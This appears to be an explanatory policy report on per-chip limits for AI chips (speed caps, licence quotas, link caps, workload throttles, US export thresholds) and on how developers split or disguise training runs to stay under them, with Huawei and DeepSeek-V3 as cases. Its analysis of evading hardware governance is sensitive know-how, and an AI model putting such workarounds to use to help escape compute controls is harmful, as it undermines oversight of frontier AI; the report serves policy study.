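# Splitting or disguising AI workloads to stay under per-chip limits

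## What a single chip can limit and how training is spread over many

AI developers train large models on specialised processors that repeat the same simple arithmetic hundreds of trillions of times a second. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and very few firms can manufacture them. Chips are harder to copy than data or software, so governments and researchers who want some control over the most capable models have considered controlling the hardware. Some proposals put the control on the chip itself. A per-chip limit is a restriction that a chip, or its maker, enforces on that chip alone, without information about what other chips are doing.

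Developers train frontier models, meaning those at or near the best of their day, on many chips at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of what such developers use. An operator who cannot get more out of each chip can add chips, train over slower networks, redesign the training run, or mix in other work to disguise the activity. These workarounds allow the restricted work to go ahead while every chip stays within its limit. They all add cost, and policymakers need to know how much and whether it would deter anyone who can already afford frontier training.

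### Five kinds of limit

A cap on speed limits how many operations a chip can do each second, usually measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. US export controls take roughly this approach. They set a performance ceiling for chips bound for certain countries, and makers design slower products to fit under it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the China region in the three months to October 2026.

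A quota of operations limits the total amount of work a chip can do but not its speed. The best-developed design is offline licensing, in which a regulator signs a digital licence that allows one particular chip a set amount of work. The chip counts down this allowance as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts or slows to a small fraction of its speed until the owner loads a new licence.

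The effect of a quota depends on what it counts. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because every AI chip already tracks them. His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, about a week's use of a current chip. But clock cycles measure time in use, so a chip that spends half its day waiting for data uses up its allowance as fast as one that calculates without pause. O’Gara and colleagues list alternatives, including arithmetic operations, energy and the volume of data moved to memory.

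Quotas remain a proposal. Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six months, since the H100 appears to have the security features the design needs. Ansari (2026) is less hopeful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, his review of twenty mechanisms, lists on-chip metering among those that are plausible but lack working prototypes. The H100 has counters for its own operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner with firmware access could interfere with them. Quotas do have a commercial precedent in the licences Intel already sells to unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

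A cap on link bandwidth slows data exchange between chips but not their arithmetic. In 2023 Nvidia sold the H800, a version of the H100 with slower chip-to-chip links, in China until tighter US rules ended the sales. So Ansari goes too far in repeating an earlier judgement that chips with inherent networking limits "do not exist today". But no existing chip has a link speed that a regulator can set, or runs fast links to approved partners and slow links to everyone else.

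Restricting which chips may connect would go further. One version is the fixed set, a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly, or not at all, with any other chip. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip would carry a cryptographic identity, check the identity of any chip that tries to exchange data with it, and block partners beyond an authorised number. Encrypting all traffic between chips and rationing the keys would have a similar effect. The H100 has circuits to encrypt its traffic with the host computer, but not its fast links to other chips. Another problem is that a network card or switch can detect only the devices attached to it, not the shape of the whole cluster. These connection restrictions are proposals too, and Ansari gives chip-level versions his lowest rating, "speculative".

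The last kind is a throttle that slows a chip when it detects a particular workload. Nvidia sold gaming cards with a throttle against cryptocurrency mining in 2021, but no maker is known to sell a chip that does this for AI training. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated the slowing mechanism on a model of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. They found that restricting the chip's internal memory could cut performance by up to 80%, and that the restriction could target particular stages of a model's work. Shrinking the L2 cache, one of the on-chip memories, severely slowed the stage in which a language model reads a prompt but had little effect on the stage in which it writes its answer. Adding delay to the same cache had the opposite effect. They simulated models in use, not in training, and did not address how the chip would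 detect the workload, which is harder to protect against an operator who wants to fool it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Five include limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay before data arrives), and three include offline licensing. Only two include limits on the rate or precision of arithmetic, although these are the only kind of cap in wide commercial use.

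Current US legislation mostly concerns where chips are, rather than per-chip limits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of more than 100,000 chips. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The Act would require a way of locating exported chips, but it would not switch off or slow a diverted chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. That requirement would come much closer to a per-chip limit.

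### How operators divide a training run

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error, and work backwards to calculate the gradient, which is the direction and amount to change each parameter to reduce the error. They then update the parameters and start again, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of times. A frontier model is too big for one chip's memory, and training it on one chip would take thousands of years, so operators divide the work among many chips, usually in three ways at once.

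In data parallelism, several copies of the model each train on different data. Each copy computes a different gradient, and the copies must exchange and average these gradients before the next step. Without this process, called gradient synchronisation, the copies would become separate models, each trained on a fraction of the data.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different chips. The first group of chips computes its layers and sends the results to the next group, and corrections pass back through the groups in reverse order. Little data moves between the groups, but the later chips sit idle while a batch fills the pipeline, and the earlier chips sit idle while it drains.

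Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across several chips. Eight chips might each do an eighth of the layer's multiplication, and they have to combine their partial results before any can continue.

The differences in traffic are large. Take a model with 100 billion parameters in 80 layers, where each layer hands on 10,000 numbers for every token (a fragment of text), at two bytes a number. Simple arithmetic gives roughly these loads:

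| Division | What crosses the network | Amount sent |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on different data | A gradient for every parameter | 400 GB from each copy, once a step |
| Layers on different chips | Results at each boundary, and corrections coming back | 0.16 GB each way per 8,000 tokens |
| Single layers split over 8 chips | Partial answers, four times per layer | 90 GB from each chip per 8,000 tokens |

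Eight chips take about 1.5 seconds to do the arithmetic for those 8,000 tokens. Sending 90 GB takes about 0.2 seconds over the fastest links between H100s. It takes 1.8 seconds, longer than the arithmetic, over a good data-centre network that carries 50 GB a second for each chip. Operators therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a node, a group of chips joined by fast links, and use the other two divisions across the slower links between nodes.

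Gradient synchronisation can use the slower network, but that network must still be fast. If 64 chips hold one copy of the model and each has a 50 GB-a-second connection, they can send the 400 GB in an eighth of a second. A single internet line of one gigabit a second would need 53 minutes. The computation between exchanges takes only seconds, so the chips would be waiting nearly all the time, and 100,000 steps would take about ten years. Slow links could therefore be expected to prevent large-scale training. This assumes that the copies synchronise fully at every step, which is current practice but can change.

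O'Gara and colleagues point out that data parallelism could let an operator split a run between supposedly separate clusters, and that better methods for training over slow networks would most weaken both limits on cluster size and reports of what a cluster is doing. They think licensing would be weakened less, because a chip uses up its allowance wherever it is.

### A run of 10^26 FLOP

The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A useful round figure is 10^26 FLOP, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model.

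An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second for the arithmetic common in training. No run sustains that. Chips wait for memory, for the network and for each other, and some break down. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. At 40% utilisation the chip delivers 4×10^14 useful FLOP a second, so the run takes

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds.

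A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which makes about 29,000 chips.

With chips limited to half the speed, the operator can still complete the run. If utilisation holds, it needs about 58,000 chips for the same hundred days, or the original 29,000 for two hundred.

A quota constrains training even less unless it is severe. Suppose each chip may do 10^21 FLOP a month. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs exactly that much from each chip and finishes the run in about 29 days, within the quota. The original cluster of 29,000 is barely slowed, because its chips stop for only about a day at the end of each month, and the run takes 103 days instead of 100. A chip that only answers customers' questions all month, at almost the same rate of arithmetic, also nearly exhausts its quota. If the quota counted clock cycles instead, that chip would use it up as fast as a training chip, however little arithmetic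 it did.

Cutting the quota to a tenth would stretch the training run on the 100,000 chips to just over nine months. But a chip serving customers would have to stop after three days, and an operator with a million chips could still finish the run in that time. Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. A per-chip quota cannot separate a small share of a huge training run from a month of ordinary business, because both use the same number of FLOP.

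### The cost multiple

To compare workarounds as different as these, it helps to have one number. The cost multiple is the cost of a training run with the workaround divided by the cost of an equally good run without it. In symbols:

cost multiple = k × (s/s′) × (u/u′) × (p′/p)

Here s is a chip's peak speed, u is its utilisation, and p is the combined hardware and electricity cost of one chip for one hour. The primed letters are the values under the limit. The factor k is how many times as much arithmetic the altered method needs to produce an equally good model.

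Extra hardware is usually the largest part of the added cost. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 10^26 run costs about $140 million. With chips half as fast at the same rent, it costs $280 million, a cost multiple of 2. If the slower chips rent for half as much, the multiple is 1 and the operator only needs more floor space. Frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so a multiple of 2 is unpleasant for them but probably not prohibitive.

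Electricity is a small part of the cost. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is 8 cents of the $2 for each chip-hour. Getting enough power to one site may be harder than paying for it.

The easiest loss to overlook is a worse model for the same arithmetic, because it doesn't appear on an invoice. Copies that synchronise rarely may learn less from the same data. If an operator needs 10% more arithmetic to make up the loss, k is 1.1. If slow links also reduce utilisation from 40% to 30%, the multiple is 1.1 × 1.33, or about 1.47. A study must report both model quality and chip utilisation to capture both factors.

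The formula does not account for delay. Running 29,000 half-speed chips for 200 days uses as many chip-hours as running 58,000 of them for 100 days, so the formula gives the same answer for both. But the smaller cluster finishes the model 100 days later, and leading developers release new models several times a year. A company racing its rivals might pay double to avoid that delay, while a government that wants one capable model for its own use might wait.

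## US export limits on each chip, and clusters built from more, weaker chips

The United States limited computer exports by the speed of each machine long before it did the same for AI chips. In the 1990s exporters needed a licence to sell a fast computer to many countries, and officials rated speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations a second. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart concluded in *Building on the Basics* (1995) that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common to control, and that this level would rise to 7,000 by 1997. Clusters, which they examined again in a 1998 study, made the problem worse because a buyer could link ordinary workstations, each far below the threshold, into a machine well above it. These clusters worked well on problems that split into nearly independent parts, but poorly on problems that needed constant exchange between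 processors. The government repeatedly raised its threshold, from 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia in 1995 to 190,000 in 2002.

### From link speed to performance density

AI training requires processors to exchange a lot of data, and the first US export rules for AI chips tested link speed as well as arithmetic speed. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export a chip to China if it met two thresholds together. The first was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions across all connections. The second was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. Chips handle short numbers faster than long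 ones, and multiplying by the bits puts both on one scale. In the Bureau's own example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both tests, with 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and links of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the arithmetic speed but cut the links to 400 gigabytes a second. The company later took the same approach with the H800, and neither chip needed a licence.

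A year later the Bureau decided that some chips outside its thresholds "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the link test and introduced two measures that depend only on arithmetic and silicon. Total processing performance, or TPP, tidies up the old speed measure:

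TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do each second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2 is there because the industry counts this as two operations. The exporter uses the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises and adds up all the processing units on the chip. The second measure divides by area:

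performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the formula uses its area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with non-planar transistors, the kind used in advanced manufacturing, counts as applicable, so a maker can't lower a chip's density by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon made with older, planar transistors.

For the H100, Nvidia advertises about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 19.4. Both are more than three times the thresholds for the stricter of the two groups that the Bureau created:

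| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Sellers could at first ship chips in the lighter group to China if they notified the Bureau and officials raised no objection within 25 days. Chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as most gaming cards, are in neither group.

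The Bureau explained that the density test "prevents the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If Nvidia had cut the H100 into four small chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below 4,800, and a buyer could combine four to recover the original speed. But each chip would still have a density of 19.4, so the new rule covers all four.

Officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported. Dropping the link test was enough to do that, since the A800's TPP is 4,992. The density test mattered more for Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, which does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a die about as large as the H100's. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9, just under the lighter group's thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2.

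A buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, and therefore nearly seven times as much silicon, all of it from advanced factories. Under the 2022 rule, a design like the four small chips would have needed no more silicon than the original. The density test still let buyers use more chips, but it greatly increased the scarce manufacturing capacity needed for each unit of speed.

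These measures also did not limit memory speed, which matters most when a model is writing its answers. The H20 can read its memory faster than the original H100. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for the best designs the rules would allow. Their designs read prompts 4% faster than a restricted chip used as the baseline, and generated text 27% faster. They modelled chips running finished models, not training them, but the result shows how much designers can improve a chip when a limit covers arithmetic and not memory. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. A few months later it agreed to grant such licences.

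### Terms for the H200, and a limit on totals

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) left the two measures and their thresholds unchanged. The treatment of chips above those thresholds changed in 2026. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800.

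The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials now consider each application to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau on its merits, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just under the TPP limit. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch before export, and the seller must show that the sales will not delay American orders.

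The January rule also caps the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A buyer can make up for slow chips by ordering more of them, but that doesn't get around this cap.

A Bureau rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the same idea to rented computing. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement for chips that a supplier knows will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes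 qualifying American-owned buyers if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, those chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Finishing in a hundred days would take 39 sites of that size. But the Bureau counts linked data centres together, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these include digitally linked sites that share resources or balance workloads. Sites that cooperate on a single training run would appear to fit that description, but the supplier would have to find out that they were linked.

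*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports discussions among experts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, some months before the rule. Several experts warned that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower than the size of run that worries the government. A lower threshold means collecting more data about ordinary customers. Others replied that most research and commercial work uses so little computing that even a reduced threshold would not affect it.

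### What 384 weaker chips cost

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best-documented attempt to replace strong chips with a larger number of weak ones. Huawei connects more of its own Ascend 910C chips because US restrictions on the factories and equipment available to Chinese designers prevent it from matching Nvidia's best chips. It did not design the 910C to fit under an American threshold, but the economics are much the same as for a buyer of deliberately slowed chips.

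In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis compared the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The NVL72 joins 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in one rack. In the table, a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP, and a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak speed at 16 bits, petaFLOP a second | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
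| Memory, terabytes | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power, kilowatts | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Energy per FLOP at peak, picojoules | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Huawei builds a faster system than Nvidia's by using 5.3 times as many chips, each about a third as fast. Huawei's system uses 3.9 times as much power.

Published speeds for the Huawei system vary slightly. In a 2025 paper on running language models on CloudMatrix 384, Huawei engineers gave 752 trillion FLOP a second for each chip, or 289 petaFLOP for the system. SemiAnalysis used 780 trillion per chip, and Huawei's September 2025 roadmap listed 800 trillion, or 307 petaFLOP for the system. These differences are too small to alter the comparison, and the number format matters more. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit decimal numbers, which double the NVL72's speed to 360 petaFLOP, but the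 910C has no equivalent mode. For developers who can train this way, the Huawei system is slower and uses about 4.6 times as much energy per operation.

The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 cost about $8 million, against roughly $3 million for an NVL72. Per unit of 16-bit speed, the Huawei system is 1.6 times as expensive, excluding electricity and assuming operators can use both systems equally well.

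### Utilisation on Ascend chips

Huawei's own training runs are the main evidence on that point. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, so only 39 billion of those parameters work on any one token. This saves arithmetic but creates a lot of traffic, because the chips must send each token to the experts that will process it. The team reached 30.0% utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9% before it divided the work differently and began overlapping communication with arithmetic. Huawei later claimed 41% after further changes.

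An earlier Huawei model, Pangu Ultra, used all of its 135 billion parameters for every token. Its developers reported using more than 50% of the peak compute of 8,192 Ascend chips, while Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. Ascend chips can evidently reach high utilization when the model suits them. However, the Ascend figure comes from Huawei, whose engineers know the hardware better than customers do.

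Other developers have had mixed results training models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-Image in January 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on Ascend chips. But GLM-Image is an image generator with about 16 billion parameters, so training it is a small test compared with training a frontier language model. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips despite help from Huawei's engineers, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

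With 30% utilisation on Ascend and 40% on Nvidia, the price multiple rises from 1.6 to about 2.1. At those rates, a run of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days would need either 129 CloudMatrix systems, which contain about 49,000 chips and cost roughly $1 billion, or 161 Nvidia racks, which contain fewer than 12,000 chips and cost about $480 million. Only part of either sum should be counted towards one run, because the owner can use the hardware for several years. If developers trained in 8-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's system without losing quality or utilisation, the multiple would double to about 4.3.

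### What grows faster than the number of chips

The costs of chips, memory, building space and most of the electricity rise in proportion to the number of chips. At full power, the Huawei clusters in this example would draw 72 megawatts and the Nvidia ones 23. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a hundred days of electricity would cost about $14 million for the Huawei clusters and $4.5 million for the Nvidia ones. Finding a site with 72 megawatts to spare is harder than paying for the electricity, though SemiAnalysis argued that this is much less of an obstacle in China, which has added generating capacity faster than the United States.

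Networking needs rise faster, partly because an operator has to cut the model into more pieces. In the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier, the eight chips sharing each layer each sent 90 GB for every 8,000 tokens. If the operator uses 16 chips of half the speed, each still has to send about 96 GB, because every chip needs the combined results. Total traffic more than doubles while the arithmetic stays the same. A chip with half the computing speed therefore needs links about as fast as before, so a cap on link speed hurts most when the chips are also weak.

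The amount of networking equipment also grows in jumps as a cluster gets larger. With 64-port switches, two layers can connect about 2,000 chips at full speed. A larger cluster needs a third layer, which can connect about 65,000 chips but requires two-thirds more switches per chip. Connecting chips is expensive at smaller scales too. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light, in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, or 18 for each chip. Nvidia can connect the 72 chips of an NVL72 with copper cables, which are cheaper and use less power, because the chips fit in one rack. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, four of them with networking equipment.

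Failures can be an even bigger problem in larger clusters. In ordinary training every chip waits for the others, so one broken part can stop the whole run. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 12,000 would stop roughly every four hours, and one of 49,000 about once an hour. If each stop lasts ten minutes, the smaller cluster loses 4% of its time and the larger one 16%. Because the larger cluster also has four times as many chips idle during each stop, it loses about sixteen times as many chip-hours. Operators can reduce these losses with faster restarts and spare machines, and the utilisation figures that developers report already include some of them. But Huawei measured its 30% utilisation on 6,000 chips, and it would be optimistic to expect the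 same on 49,000 without more engineering.

### When the buyer cannot get more chips

All these calculations assume that the buyer can get as many chips as it wants. A frontier developer that can afford to pay double for a training run may still be unable to buy four times as many chips if factories don't make enough. On this view, if the controls work, they do so by restricting supply, and efficiency is secondary.

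The figures for 2026 support much of this objection. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January terms would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make that year. That implies a domestic output of less than 500,000. The 49,000 Ascend chips in the example would take up about a tenth of that output for a hundred days. China could manage this even with many other developers and services competing for the chips, but frontier runs have grown. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days would need about 490,000 Ascend chips, roughly a whole year's production.

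Memory may also run short. Since December 2024 the Bureau has required a licence to send China high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. The CloudMatrix 384 has more than three and a half times as much memory as the NVL72, so building with weaker chips takes more of this restricted component for a similar amount of arithmetic. SemiAnalysis traced much of the memory in Huawei's chips to Samsung and many of the dies to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Tighter rules have made both sources harder for Huawei to use.

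Efficiency still matters when supply is short, because every loss comes out of a fixed stock. For a buyer with 500,000 chips, a fall in utilisation from 40% to 30% wastes as much computing as losing 125,000 chips, and the buyer cannot purchase replacements. The density test has a similar effect. A foundry that makes H20s instead of H100s gets about a seventh of the arithmetic performance from the same silicon, however much the customer will pay.

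Under the H200 terms, buyers would need no workaround, because a million H200s would be enough for about 34 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. How many reach Chinese developers depends partly on the Chinese government. According to Tang and Tran, Chinese regulators have approved imports selectively, reportedly making some approvals conditional on buying domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio, and have cautioned companies against buying foreign chips they do not strictly need.

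## DeepSeek-V3, trained on chips with slowed links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia sold in China. The company published the design of the run and the chip-hours it took, so the case is unusually good evidence of how much a cap on link bandwidth hinders a capable developer.

### What Nvidia removed

Nvidia designed the A800 and the H800 to fall below the link threshold in the October 2022 rule. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that the company put the A800 into production in the third quarter of 2022. The H800 followed in 2023, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used it. Nvidia declined to say exactly how the H800 differed from the H100, but an early report relayed by Data Center Dynamics put the H800's links at about 300 gigabytes a second.

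*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a higher figure of 400 gigabytes a second for the H800's links, compared with 900 for the H100. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter mainly for scientific simulation. AI training relies on shorter numbers, and DeepSeek's utilisation figures assume that the H800 kept the H100's full 16-bit speed.

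| Chip | 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | Links, gigabytes a second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 520 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 780 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 1,100 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 2,470 |

The last column shows how many operations a chip can do in the time its links take to carry one byte. The H800 has the same links as the A800 but three times the arithmetic speed, so it is much more likely to be left waiting for data.

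The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier gives a rough idea of how much the cut in link speed would raise costs for an operator who changed nothing. When eight chips share each layer, each chip sends 90 GB for every 8,000 tokens. That takes 0.2 seconds over an H100's links, which carry 450 GB a second in each direction, and 0.45 seconds over an H800's, which carry 200. The arithmetic takes 1.5 seconds on either chip. If the chips never calculate and communicate at the same time, the H800s take about 15% longer, which at the same rent is a cost multiple of 1.15.

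### Reducing the traffic

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Most of its 61 layers contain 256 small sub-networks called experts. Each of these layers sends a token to eight of them and to one more that processes every token. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion FLOP of training computation per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token. As in Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, the design reduces computation but adds traffic between chips.

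DeepSeek's clearest response to the slowed links was to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits single layers across chips. Zhao and colleagues say they did without it in training because it is inefficient when link bandwidth is limited. Tensor parallelism also helps fit a large model into memory, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. It divided the layers among 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts across many chips. It also recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, and stored others as 8-bit numbers. Meta, which had full-speed links, split each layer of Llama 3.1 405B across eight H100s. The link cap may not have been DeepSeek's only reason for avoiding tensor parallelism. The technical report calls the method "costly" without mentioning the cap, and splitting layers brings less benefit when the experts are small.

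DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts in at most four nodes, to reduce traffic on the slower network between nodes. It placed the experts of each layer on 64 chips in eight nodes. The links inside a node carry 200 gigabytes a second each way, but the network between nodes carries only 50 gigabytes a second for each chip. A token crosses that network once for each node it is sent to, and the chip that receives it forwards it over the faster links to any others that need it. Each token uses eight experts, so without the restriction it could cross the network eight times. If the model chose experts at random, they would occupy about 5.3 nodes on average, so the restriction removes about a quarter of the average traffic and half of the worst case.

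The export rule had little to do with this restriction. The bottleneck was the network between nodes, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the same network speed for Meta's H100 clusters. The slowed links had capacity to spare, so faster ones would have made little difference at this step. DeepSeek calculated that the links could deliver each token to an average of 3.2 experts per node without adding delay, but each token went to eight experts spread over four nodes, an average of two per node.

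Using 8-bit numbers also reduced traffic. DeepSeek sent tokens to their experts in 8 bits, half the usual size, but returned the results in 16 bits to protect accuracy, so the round trip for each number took three bytes instead of four. The larger benefit was faster arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of its multiplication in 8 bits, which in theory doubles a chip's speed and would have helped just as much on an H100. In tests on two smaller models, the change altered the training loss, a measure of the model's error, by less than 0.25%. However, faster arithmetic makes slow links a bigger problem, because the chips have less time to exchange data before they need it.

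### Hiding the rest

Communication between nodes still took about as long as the arithmetic. If the chips had alternated between the two, they would have been idle half the time and the run would have cost roughly twice as much.

DeepSeek avoided most of this loss with a schedule called DualPipe. It pairs a batch passing forward through the layers with another passing backward, and cuts the work on both into short pieces. While a chip does arithmetic for one batch, the network carries data for the other. The engineers also fed batches into the pipeline from both ends, so fewer chips sat idle while it filled and drained. This required the chips to hold two copies of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues still measured 2.06 seconds of idle time in a 19.9-second training step, or about 10%.

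DualPipe would also have been useful on H100s. The traffic it hides mostly crosses the network between nodes, and DeepSeek's engineers found DualPipe more efficient than older schedules even where communication is light.

DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to send, receive and forward tokens while the others did arithmetic. If the run's speed was proportional to the number of units doing arithmetic, this made it take at most 18% longer. Only part of that increase can come from the slower links, because an H100 would also have needed many of these units to handle traffic to and from the network. The engineers asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for moving data.

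### Estimating utilisation

A common rule of thumb puts training at six FLOP per active parameter per token. Two are for the forward pass, which multiplies and adds, and four are for the backward pass. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

The company reported 2.664 million H800 hours for this stage, or 9.6×10^9 chip-seconds. Each chip therefore did about 343 trillion useful FLOP a second, which is 35% of its 16-bit peak.

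Zhao and colleagues report a higher utilisation of 38.9%, almost entirely because they count more FLOP per token. They count 250 billion, while the rule of thumb gives 222 billion, mainly because it leaves out the arithmetic that compares each token with earlier ones. They also report 43.7%, which includes comparisons with later tokens that a language model doesn't use.

The reported chip-hours are plausible for a run of this size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to DeepSeek-V3 and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours for its full training, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

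The same division works for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta gives its training compute as 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page covering the whole model family, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B version.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | Up to 16,384 H100s |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training FLOP | 3.3×10^24 | 3.8×10^25 |
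| Chip-hours, millions | 2.66 | 30.84 |
| Useful FLOP a second per chip, trillions | 343 | 342 |
| Share of 16-bit peak | 35% | 35% |
| Developer's own figure | 38.9% or 43.7% | 38% to 43% |

The two results are almost identical, but the slowed links could still have slowed DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, and its chips reached only 17% of their 8-bit peak. Meta used 16-bit arithmetic, which has a lower peak speed, so its chips came closer to their 16-bit peak.

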